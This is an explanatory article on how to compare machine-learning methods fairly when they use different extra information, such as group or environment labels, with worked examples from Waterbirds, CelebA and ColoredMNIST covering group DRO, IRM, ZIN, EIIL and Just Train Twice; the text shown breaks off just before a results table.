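# Fair comparison of machine-learning methods that use different information

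## What a benchmark table compares and what counts as extra information

Machine-learning researchers usually compare methods by running them on a shared dataset and listing their scores in a table, one row per method. The methods often use different information, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better algorithm, though readers tend to assume it does. One method may learn from labelled examples alone, while another also has annotations saying where each image came from, or a validation set that resembles the test data. Comparing such methods fairly depends partly on experimental design and partly on deciding what the table is for. Most of the evidence comes from image and text classification, where training data often contain misleading regularities and a few additional labels can do a lot to counter them.

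A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y, such as the kind of bird in it. An algorithm fits the classifier's parameters on a training set. The developer keeps a separate validation set for model selection, which means choosing the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training itself does not fit) and the checkpoint, the point in training from which to take the final model. A test set then supplies the score for the table. The usual baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training that looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss ℓ over the n training examples:

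θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

External information is anything a method receives beyond the labelled training examples that every method in the comparison gets. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) needs only those labelled examples.

What makes external information valuable is a weakness of ERM. A spurious attribute is a feature that goes with the label in training but need not do so at test time. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are in front of water, a classifier can lower its average loss by looking at the background, and it will then fail on a duck in a forest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute, so that two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. A group label says which group an example belongs to. The usual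 score is worst-group accuracy:

WGA(f) = min over g ∈ G of acc(f, g)

Here G is the set of groups and acc(f, g) is the share of test examples in group g that f classifies correctly. With standard settings, ERM reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on the bird photographs of Sagawa and colleagues.

Other annotations indicate the spurious attribute less directly. An environment label (or domain label) records an example's source or collection conditions, such as the hospital that took an X-ray. An algorithm has to infer the spurious attribute from how the environments differ. An invariance pair is two inputs with the same task-relevant content that differ in something the prediction should ignore, such as the same bird on two backgrounds.

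### Three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, because few of the blond people are men. The group counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training with group-aware priors, and the totals come from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets.

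| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds, all images** | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| **CelebA, all images** | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
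| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. A model that got all of them wrong would lose only about one percentage point of average training accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would probably fall sharply. Labels that identify those 56 images can therefore matter a lot, even though the images are so few.

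The Waterbirds validation set has 133 birds of this kind, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately spread each type of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups more reliably and tune all methods stably. They noted that a developer would typically split validation data from the training data at random, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. CelebA keeps its official split, and its validation set is about as skewed as its training set. Its test set has only 180 blond men, so each image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

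ColoredMNIST, a variant of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has environments in place of annotated groups. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced it, along with an algorithm of the same name as the paper (IRM) that learns from environment labels. The class label indicates whether a digit is below 5, but random flips make it wrong for 25% of the images. Each image is red or green, and the colour disagrees with the class label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only the digit can reach at most 75% accuracy in any environment, while one that uses only the colour reaches 80% and 90% in the training environments and 10% in the test environment.

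The size of ColoredMNIST depends on the version. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) lists 30,000 images for each training environment and 10,000 for the test environment, while *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) lists 25,000 and 10,000. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) divides 70,000 images among three environments, holds out each in turn and averages the results. ERM scores 52.0% in that paper's main table and 17.1% in the original one, although both tables call the dataset ColoredMNIST.

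### Two questions a table can answer

Suppose a paper contains this table, with invented numbers:

| Method | Information used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Class labels | 70% |
| B | Class labels and group labels | 85% |

Methods A and B differ in both their algorithms and the information they use, and no row of the table changes only one of these. The 15-point difference could come entirely from the group labels. Perhaps A would also reach 85% if its developer used the labels to sample the four groups equally often. The difference could also come entirely from B's algorithm, in which case B would do as well with class labels alone. Or the labels and the algorithm might help only when used together, and then there is no unique way to divide the gain between them. Running A with group labels and B without them would show which explanation is right, though B may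 need some adapting. When the training data had no group labels, Yang and colleagues let group-based methods treat each class as a group.

Published tables sometimes include the missing rows. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for upweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. Upweighting samples all groups equally often, while group DRO minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst. Both trained with the same group labels, so the 3.4-point difference between them is evidence about the algorithms (the standard deviations are 1.3 and 1.1 points). But giving the labels to upweighting, a very simple algorithm, was enough to produce 24.3 of the 27.7 points that separate ERM from group DRO.

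The original ColoredMNIST table in *Invariant Risk Minimization* is an even cleaner example because it lists the same algorithm, ERM, twice. ERM scored 17.1% on the coloured test images and 73.0% when both the training and test images were grey. The whole 55.9-point difference comes from knowing in advance to ignore colour. IRM, which had to infer this from the environment labels, scored 66.9%. The table labels the grey row "oracle" so that readers will not mistake it for a competing method.

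Comparing A with B is unfair if the question is which algorithm makes better use of the same information. Answering that question requires comparing rows with equal information and consistent tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that differences from inconsistent tuning "may be misattributed to the algorithms under study".

A user choosing a method instead needs to know which combination of algorithm and information to adopt, given what they can obtain. A hospital that already records which scanner produced each image has environment labels at no extra cost, so a table that compares a method using those labels with plain ERM is fair for that hospital. A user who would have to pay annotators also needs the table to include the cost of the labels. A table in which every method uses the same group labels may rank the algorithms correctly and still not help a user who cannot get those labels.

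Answering the package question can also mean considering options that a benchmark's rules exclude. Domain generalization studies classifiers that must work in an environment unseen in training. A common test is to train a classifier on photographs and other pictures, then use it to classify cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the easiest approach for someone who really wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. They ask benchmark designers for rules that are well defined, well motivated and realistic.

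### Declared information and leakage

Data leakage, a different fault from unequal information, occurs when training or tuning uses something that would not be available in real use, so the test score overstates how well the model will do. An obvious example is giving a model monthly salaries when it should predict yearly salaries. A subtler one is including X-rays of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a case in Rotated MNIST, where each environment shows digits rotated by a different angle. The usual version builds every environment from the same 1,000 digits, so the model is trained on the test digits at other angles. They considered this leakage of test data and gave each environment its own digits.

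Using group labels in training is not leakage, even though the labels are absent when the model is used. The model that group DRO produces takes only the image as input, so its test accuracy is a valid estimate of how it will do on new images of the same kinds. A reader can still object to comparing that accuracy with ERM's, whereas a score inflated by leakage is wrong even when it isn't compared with anything.

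Some practices are fair or unfair depending on what a paper discloses. One is oracle selection, which means choosing hyperparameters using data from the test distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark, but they report results that use it, clearly marked and with a limit on the number of times the test environment is consulted. They also observe that some papers do not explain how hyperparameters were chosen, so test data may have been used.

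### Privileged information

The idea that a learner may have more information in training than in use is older than these benchmarks. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, first proposed it as "master-class" learning, in which a teacher adds to what students find in textbooks. He later renamed it learning using privileged information, as *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013) recounts. Each training example is a triple (x, x\*, y), where x is the ordinary input, x\* the privileged information and y the label. The trained classifier receives only x. In one of Vapnik's examples, x was an image of a digit and x\* a poetic description of it, and the descriptions were more useful for learning than higher-resolution images. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) gives a medical example in which x is a biopsy image, x\* is the written medical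 report and y is a diagnosis of cancerous or healthy.

Information that is absent at test time can still help during training. Vapnik's algorithm, SVM+, builds on the support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between classes that keeps training examples at least a set distance away but allows some violations. SVM+ models the size of each violation as a function of x\*, so it can use the privileged part to identify hard examples. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* instead proposes training a teacher model on x\*, then training a student on x to match both the true labels and the teacher's graded predictions.

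*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much x\* could help from how much a method benefits from it. The "potential" is the difference in expected loss between an idealized learner that never sees x\* and one that has it even at prediction time. "Realization" concerns how much of that advantage remains once x\* is removed, and a bad way of removing it can lose the entire advantage. A poor score for a method with extra labels therefore does not show that the labels were worthless.

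Group labels fit Vapnik's definition because they are attached to training examples and are missing at test time. External information is a broader category that includes labels on validation images, which need not be used to fit the model, and pretrained weights, which belong to no particular example. It also includes unlabelled test inputs, which are available at test time.

### Where information enters

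Extra information can enter through model selection as well as training, though model selection is easier to overlook. When Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, upweighting and group DRO, they chose the checkpoint for each model that had the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On Waterbirds that choice requires 1,199 group labels, so even the ERM result depends on them. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) concluded that access to group information matters most for model selection and not so much during training.

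Methods usually use pairs in the training objective, for instance by adding a penalty when the model treats the two members differently. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the inputs, adds similar knowledge without curated pairs, since the developer decides which alterations should leave the label unchanged. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz view augmentation as a way of removing features. They rule out rotating the training images on Rotated MNIST, where the designers know beforehand that only rotation changes.

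A pretrained network contains information from its earlier training data. Sagawa and colleagues started their image models from pretrained weights, so those models learned from more than the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Pretraining distorts a comparison only when models in different rows start from different weights. Yang and colleagues found that larger and more diverse pretraining datasets consistently raised worst-group performance.

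A method may also use the test inputs without their labels. Researchers call this unsupervised domain adaptation and treat it as a separate problem from domain generalization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list nine such problem settings, from supervised learning to continual learning, by the data each one allows. These names prevent some unequal comparisons, but they don't specify which validation labels, pairs or pretrained weights a method may use. A method's information setting is everything it may use in training, in model selection and at test time.

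## Group and environment labels used in training

A training algorithm that has group labels can give more weight to the examples that go against the spurious correlation. If it has only environment labels, it first has to find out which correlations change between environments.

### Balancing the groups

Subsampling is the simplest use of group labels. Before training, the developer discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795, and the background no longer predicts the kind of bird. Group reweighting, which Sagawa and colleagues call upweighting, keeps all the images but uses each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

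Although subsampling can discard 95% of the data, Idrissi and colleagues found it slightly better than reweighting on average over four datasets (78.8% against 78.4% worst-group accuracy) and several times faster. In their toy problem, a large model trained with reweighting keeps seeing the same few minority examples and can memorize them by their noise, so its worst-group accuracy declines unless training stops at the right time.

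Both procedures fix the influence of each group in advance. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) adjusts it during training, according to how badly the model is doing on each group. Its objective replaces ERM's average over all examples with the largest of the group averages:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of max over g ∈ G of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternates between two updates:

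q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

θ ← θ − α Σ_g q_g ∇L_g(θ)

The numbers η and α are step sizes. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups each start with a weight of 25%, the loss is 1.2 on waterbirds on land and 0.2 on every other group, and η is 0.1. One update raises the weight of waterbirds on land to 26.9%. If the losses stayed the same, that weight would reach 47.5% after ten updates and 87% after thirty. In practice, the loss on that group falls as its weight grows, and another group may then have the highest loss.

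*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sketches a simpler version of the algorithm, which repeatedly computes the group losses and trains only on the group with the largest loss. According to Sagawa and colleagues, changing the weights gradually instead of putting all the weight on the worst group is important for stability. *STaR-DRO* (2026) further modifies the update by smoothing each group's loss over time and dividing it by the average for the groups in the current batch, so that the large losses of early training do not dominate later weights.

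The benefit of adaptive weights over fixed ones depends on whether the loss is convex. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if it is, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as minimizing the worst-case loss. Such weights may not exist for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. In a counterexample with two data points, the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

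In the results of Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO has a large advantage on only one of four datasets. The task in MultiNLI is to tell whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is a mention of an identity such as a religion.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
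|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Sagawa and colleagues also found a large difference on MultiNLI, where group DRO scored 77.7%, ERM 66.4% and upweighting only 64.8%. Sampling the rare groups so often seems to have lowered the model's accuracy on the others. In a later benchmark on five image datasets, however, equal sampling of groups beat group DRO on all of them except CelebA (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*).

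The labels also appear less valuable in this table. On Waterbirds, the best method with group labels is 3.6 points ahead of ERM, compared with 27.7 points in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Most of the change comes from ERM, which rose from 63.7% to 85.5%. Both teams chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but they searched different hyperparameters, so better tuning of ERM is a likely reason.

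Tuning matters for group DRO too, because group labels don't help once a model fits its training data perfectly. Every group then has a training loss near zero, leaving no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% under standard settings. A much stronger penalty on large parameters kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly. ERM then fit the other groups at the expense of the smallest and scored 37.8%, while group DRO scored 86.7%, about 49 points higher.

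Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a hyperparameter, so that training favours the small groups more. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Looking for a stable cue

ColoredMNIST shows how environment labels help when there are no group labels. During training, an algorithm without environment labels sees only the pooled figures for the two cues, shape and colour:

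| | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Training environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Both training environments pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

On the pooled data, a classifier that uses both colour and shape does best by following colour whenever the two disagree, because colour is right and shape wrong for 21.25% of the images, while the reverse is true for only 11.25%. This strategy fails at test time, but the environment labels make the problem detectable beforehand, because colour's accuracy changes between environments and shape's does not.

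But an algorithm has to look for that difference. The colour rule is right 80% of the time in its worse environment, compared with 75% for the shape rule, so group DRO would still learn the colour rule if the two environments were its groups. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves more generally that, under some technical conditions, minimizing the worst environment's loss is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' losses. With group labels, group DRO would learn the shape rule instead, because the colour rule gets every image wrong in the groups where colour and label disagree.

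Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches for stability explicitly. It looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one classifier w on top of it is the best possible classifier in every training environment at once:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing R^e(w∘Φ) in every environment e

R^e is the average loss in environment e. Because each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, this is hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty in place of the constraints:

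minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

In this version, Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a dummy number that multiplies it. If making all predictions more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w is not zero, so the penalty is positive.

On ColoredMNIST, a colour rule fitted to the pooled data gives 85% probability to the label that the colour suggests. That is too low where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and too high where it agrees 80% of the time, so the slopes used in the penalty are −0.087 and +0.087. A shape rule that gives 75% probability to the label that the shape suggests matches the actual rate of agreement in both environments, so it has no penalty. The colour rule has the lower ordinary loss, 0.85 against 1.12 when summed over the two environments, so the objective favours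 the shape rule over this colour rule only when λ is above about 19. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tried values of λ from 100 to a million.

Environment labels help only if the unstable cue's correlation with the target changes between environments while the stable cue's does not. Splitting a dataset at random gives two environments with the same correlations, so IRM can learn nothing from the split, and splitting it by an arbitrary variable can make the stable cue look unstable. The guarantee in *Invariant Risk Minimization* covers linear models and requires more environments as the representation gets larger, although two were enough in the paper's experiments. The IRMv1 penalty also only approximates the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* found that IRMv1 can fail on variants of ColoredMNIST, most clearly when colour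 is the stable cue.

### Two worlds with the same pooled data

Without the environment labels, a cleverer algorithm might still seem able to discover that shape is the cue to trust. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that this is impossible in general. They constructed a second world in which colour is stable and shape is the cue that changes, and chose the numbers so that the pooled training data look exactly the same:

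| | Shape-stable world | Colour-stable world |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees, environments 1 and 2 | 75% and 75% | 80% and 70% |
| Colour agrees, environments 1 and 2 | 80% and 90% | 85% and 85% |
| Pooled: both cues agree with the label | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Pooled: only colour agrees | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Pooled: only shape agrees | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Pooled: neither agrees | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Test accuracy of a shape rule | 75% | 10% |
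| Test accuracy of a colour rule | 10% | 85% |

The pooled rows match because the two cues make their errors independently within each environment. Both cues agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the images in the shape-stable world, and in the same share, 0.85 × 0.75, in the colour-stable world. An algorithm that receives only pooled images and labels has the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same classifier, and any classifier that does well in one world fails in the other. More images of the same kind would not help, because the two pooled distributions are identical, but environment labels would let the algorithm tell the worlds apart.

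Lin and colleagues tested this on real images by building MCOLOR, a version of ColoredMNIST in which colour is the stable cue. Two of the methods they ran are designed to work without environment labels. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers the environments using an ERM model, and Learning from Failure emphasizes the examples that a simpler model gets wrong. The oracle is ERM trained on the stable cue alone.

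| Method | Environment labels | ColoredMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, stable cue only (oracle) | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |

EIIL does as well as IRM on ColoredMNIST without environment labels because it relies instead on an assumption that happens to be true of that dataset. The MCOLOR column shows this dependence, and a reader who saw only the ColoredMNIST column could wrongly conclude that environment labels are worthless.

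Lin and colleagues call a feature "stable" if it is a direct cause of the label. Their general theorem is that any pooled distribution in which a label has stable and spurious features could also have been generated, exactly, by a different division of the features in which at least one of the spurious features is stable. This does not imply that both explanations are equally plausible. Someone who knows that people label digits by their shape can reject the explanation in which colour is stable, but that knowledge does not come from the pooled data. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions more explicitly when they propose methods that do not use environment labels.

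### Using other variables to find environments

Lin and colleagues propose ZIN, a method that uses an additional variable Z instead of full environment labels. Z comes with each example, and might be the time or place of a photograph. One part of the algorithm uses Z to divide the examples into environments so that the invariance penalty is as large as possible. At the same time, the classifier is trained to keep that penalty small.

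This works if Z satisfies two conditions. Write X_v for the stable features, X_s for a spurious one, ρ(Z) for a division into environments and H for the remaining uncertainty about the label Y:

1. H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Once the stable features are known, no division based on Z reveals anything more about the label.
2. For every spurious feature X_s, some ρ gives H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) < H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed amount. Some division based on Z exposes each spurious feature as unstable.

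Lin and colleagues prove that, under further technical assumptions, ZIN finds the stable features if and only if both conditions hold. Condition 1 rules out making environments freely from the inputs and labels. Otherwise, an algorithm could put all images whose shape agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in another. Shape would then agree with the label always in the first environment and never in the second, so it would look completely unreliable even though it is the stable cue.

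ZIN's results depend on what Z contains. In a CelebA task where the label is smiling and the spurious attribute is gender, Z consisted of other annotations, such as whether the person is young or wears glasses. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one such annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM scored 47.6%, and IRM with gender labels scored 75.0%. The results table correctly lists ZIN as having no environment index, but ZIN still used up to seven annotations per image that ERM did not have.

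Lin and colleagues tested this objection on house prices by giving ZIN's extra variable Z, the year of construction, to EIIL and to HRM (heterogeneous risk minimization), another method that infers environments. EIIL's error rose slightly. HRM's average test error fell from 0.462 to 0.422, but its worst-case error rose from 0.572 to 0.587, still well above ZIN's 0.482. ZIN's advantage on this dataset therefore does not come merely from having the extra variable.

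### Inferring the missing labels

Methods that infer groups or environments from the training data alone need an assumption about which cue is spurious. EIIL assumes that an ordinary model relies on the spurious cue. It trains a reference model with ERM, finds the division of the training data on which that model most violates the IRM criterion, and trains an invariant model on the two parts. On ColoredMNIST the reference model follows colour, so the division separates the images whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour does not. Colour therefore always agrees with the label in one part and never in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. On MCOLOR the reference model also follows colour, so the same steps discard colour even though it is the cue that should have been kept.

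Just Train Twice makes a similar assumption when it gives extra weight to the training examples that an early ERM model gets wrong. In *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) point out that models also misclassify mislabelled and corrupted images, which should get less weight. Their method, GraSP, represents each example by the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's parameters and looks for clusters within each class. For logistic regression, this gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction error, so correctly classified examples shrink towards zero and misclassified ones stay spread out. GraSP assumes that a minority group forms a cluster while outliers are isolated. On Waterbirds, clustering by gradients matched the true groups much better than clustering by image features. With k-means, the agreement score,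 which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.72 for gradients and 0.39 for image features.

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, rely on a second dataset. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute ŝ by maximizing

I(y; ŝ) + γ KL( P_train(y | ŝ) ‖ P_comparison(y | ŝ) )

The first term is the mutual information between ŝ and the class label in the training data, so ŝ should predict the label well. The second term measures how much the relation between ŝ and the label differs between the training and comparison data, so a stable cue would contribute nothing to it. The standard Waterbirds validation set would make very informative comparison data, because waterbirds appear in 85% of the training images with a water background but in only 22% of the validation images with one.

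Han and Zou present GIC as needing no additional information, because the comparison data may be a validation set, an unlabelled sample of test data or an uneven resample of the training set. But if the comparison data come from outside the training set, knowing which dataset an example belongs to amounts to a two-valued environment label. Resampling the training set adds no information, since the impossibility result applies to anything computed from pooled inputs and labels, so the resampling rule has to contain the missing assumption.

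### When inferred groups are good enough

Inferred groups may not be useful even when the guess about the spurious cue is correct. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) derived two criteria that inferred groups must meet before invariance training can remove the spurious cues. Their analysis assumes that stable and spurious features are independent given the label.

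**Falsity exposure** requires that if a function of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in every group, it is unrelated to the label. Otherwise the function looks stable and the model will keep using it. EIIL's division into a majority and a minority can violate this criterion when there are two spurious cues. Suppose digits have a misleading colour and a weaker misleading patch. The reference model follows colour when the two conflict, so the division depends on colour alone. The patch then agrees with the label equally often in both groups and looks stable.

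The class labels must occur in the same proportions in every group. Chen and colleagues found that on MultiNLI the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one of EIIL's two groups and 0.17 in the other. A cue that is right 75% of the time for either label gives odds of 3 to 1 when the labels are balanced. With these ratios, when the cue points to the first label, that label has a probability of 90% in one group (odds of 3 × 2.87) and 34% in the other (3 × 0.17). An invariance penalty would therefore count the cue as unstable, even though it is equally accurate in both groups.

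Earlier methods also violate the criteria in other ways. Arbitrary clusters of the spurious features guarantee neither criterion, and groups based on how strongly those features predict the label violate label balance. These faults do not show up on ColoredMNIST, which has one binary spurious cue and equally common labels, so EIIL's groups meet both criteria there.

Chen and colleagues designed a method called SCILL to meet both. It divides the data until the reference model's prediction has no relation to the label within each group, then reweights the examples to balance the labels. They tested it on digits with a misleading colour and patch, where the best stable rule scores 75%. They built the groups from the true spurious cues so that the reference model's errors would not affect the results. With oracle selection, training scored 70.2% with SCILL's groups and 63.9% with the majority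 and minority groups. When they unbalanced the labels, SCILL's score fell to 59.4%.

SCILL still needs a reference model that relies on the spurious cues, and that model can introduce extra information. For sentence pairs, Chen and colleagues used a reference model trained on hand-crafted syntactic features for both SCILL and EIIL. They trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, where word overlap no longer predicts that one sentence follows from the other. With model selection on ordinary validation data, SCILL scored 69.1%, EIIL 65.4% and ERM 64.9%. The comparison between SCILL and EIIL is fair in this respect, but ERM was trained without the researchers' knowledge of which features were misleading.

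Relying on a reference model is riskier when the spurious feature takes longer to learn. Joshi and colleagues tested this with SpuCoSun, a dataset that pairs each of four kinds of scene with a generated object. In the fast version, the object is always of one type, such as a golf ball for recreational scenes. In the slow version, it varies and may be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball. In the table below, SPARE is another method that infers groups from a reference model, and PDE is another that uses true group labels.

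| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy, fast | Worst-group accuracy, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Inferred | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Inferred | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Inferred | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Equal sampling of groups | True | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | True | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| PDE | True | 66.0% | 67.6% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that group inference works less well for features that models learn late. They attribute this to the reference model already using some of the real scene features by the time it has learned the object, so that its mistakes no longer identify the minority groups. The results for Just Train Twice and SPARE fit this, with drops of 7.7 and 4.1 points. EIIL did not drop, and on the slow version it scored about the same as group DRO with true labels. The best score with true labels on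 that version was still 4 points higher than EIIL's, whereas on the fast version SPARE matched the methods that had true labels in training. Joshi and colleagues tuned every method, including those that inferred their training groups, on validation data with group labels.

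## Labels used only to choose the model

A method that trains without group labels can still benefit from them, because researchers often use group labels on the validation set to decide which trained model to report. Idrissi and colleagues, for example, tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and trained each Waterbirds model for 360 epochs (passes through the training data). Checking every epoch of every setting gives 18,000 candidate models. The selection rule is

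k\* = arg max over k of min over g ∈ G of acc_val(f_k, g)

where acc_val(f_k, g) is the accuracy of candidate k on the validation images in group g.

The group labels affect the final model only through the choice of k\*. A choice among 18,000 candidates conveys at most about 14 bits (log₂ 18,000), far less than 1,199 group labels contain. But candidates with nearly the same average accuracy can have very different worst-group accuracies, and then a few bits are enough to separate a good model from a bad one.

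### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, set out to approach the worst-group accuracy of group DRO without group labels in training. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train an "identification" model with ERM for T epochs.
2. Put every training example that this model misclassifies into an error set E.
3. Make a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
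4. Train the final model on the new set with ERM.

The final model therefore minimizes

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

and setting λ to 1 gives ordinary ERM.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. The largest part of the error set, about 53% as calculated from the published figures, was waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model gets these wrong because waterbirds are rare in training. Leaving waterbirds on water out of the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random image from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. The error set therefore acts as a rough substitute for group labels, since the number of images from each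 group matters much more than which images they are.

How well the error set substitutes for group labels depends on T, the number of epochs the identification model trains. A model that trains for too long fits nearly all the training images and leaves almost no errors to collect, while one that stops too early makes less informative mistakes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. Developers can't tell from class labels alone which value of T gives an error set rich in minority images, so they choose T by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Computing that accuracy requires group labels, so the method depends on them even though it never trains on them.

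The main claim for JTT is that it closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. That figure is the average of the shares in the last row:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Share of the gap that JTT closes | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% |

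Liu and colleagues tuned all of these methods on validation data with group labels, so the comparison between ERM and JTT is fair in that respect. They add that on CivilComments, simply balancing the class labels does about as well as group DRO, which makes the 95% figure less impressive.

The claim was poorly supported when Idrissi and colleagues ran the same methods on the same four datasets. JTT averaged 74.1%, ERM 73.5% and group DRO 80.5%, so JTT closed only about 9% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. JTT clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments. Reweighting the classes to equal size, which needs no second model, averaged 76.2%. Most of the change from the earlier results came from ERM, which scored 79.7% on CelebA, up from 47.2%. JTT may also have been at a disadvantage because it had six hyperparameters to tune and ERM had four, but both got 50 trials, so the search covered JTT's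 options more thinly. JTT's CelebA score had a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

### The cost of selecting by average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested how much JTT depends on validation group labels by tuning it for average validation accuracy instead. They did the same for Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO, which also train without group labels. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

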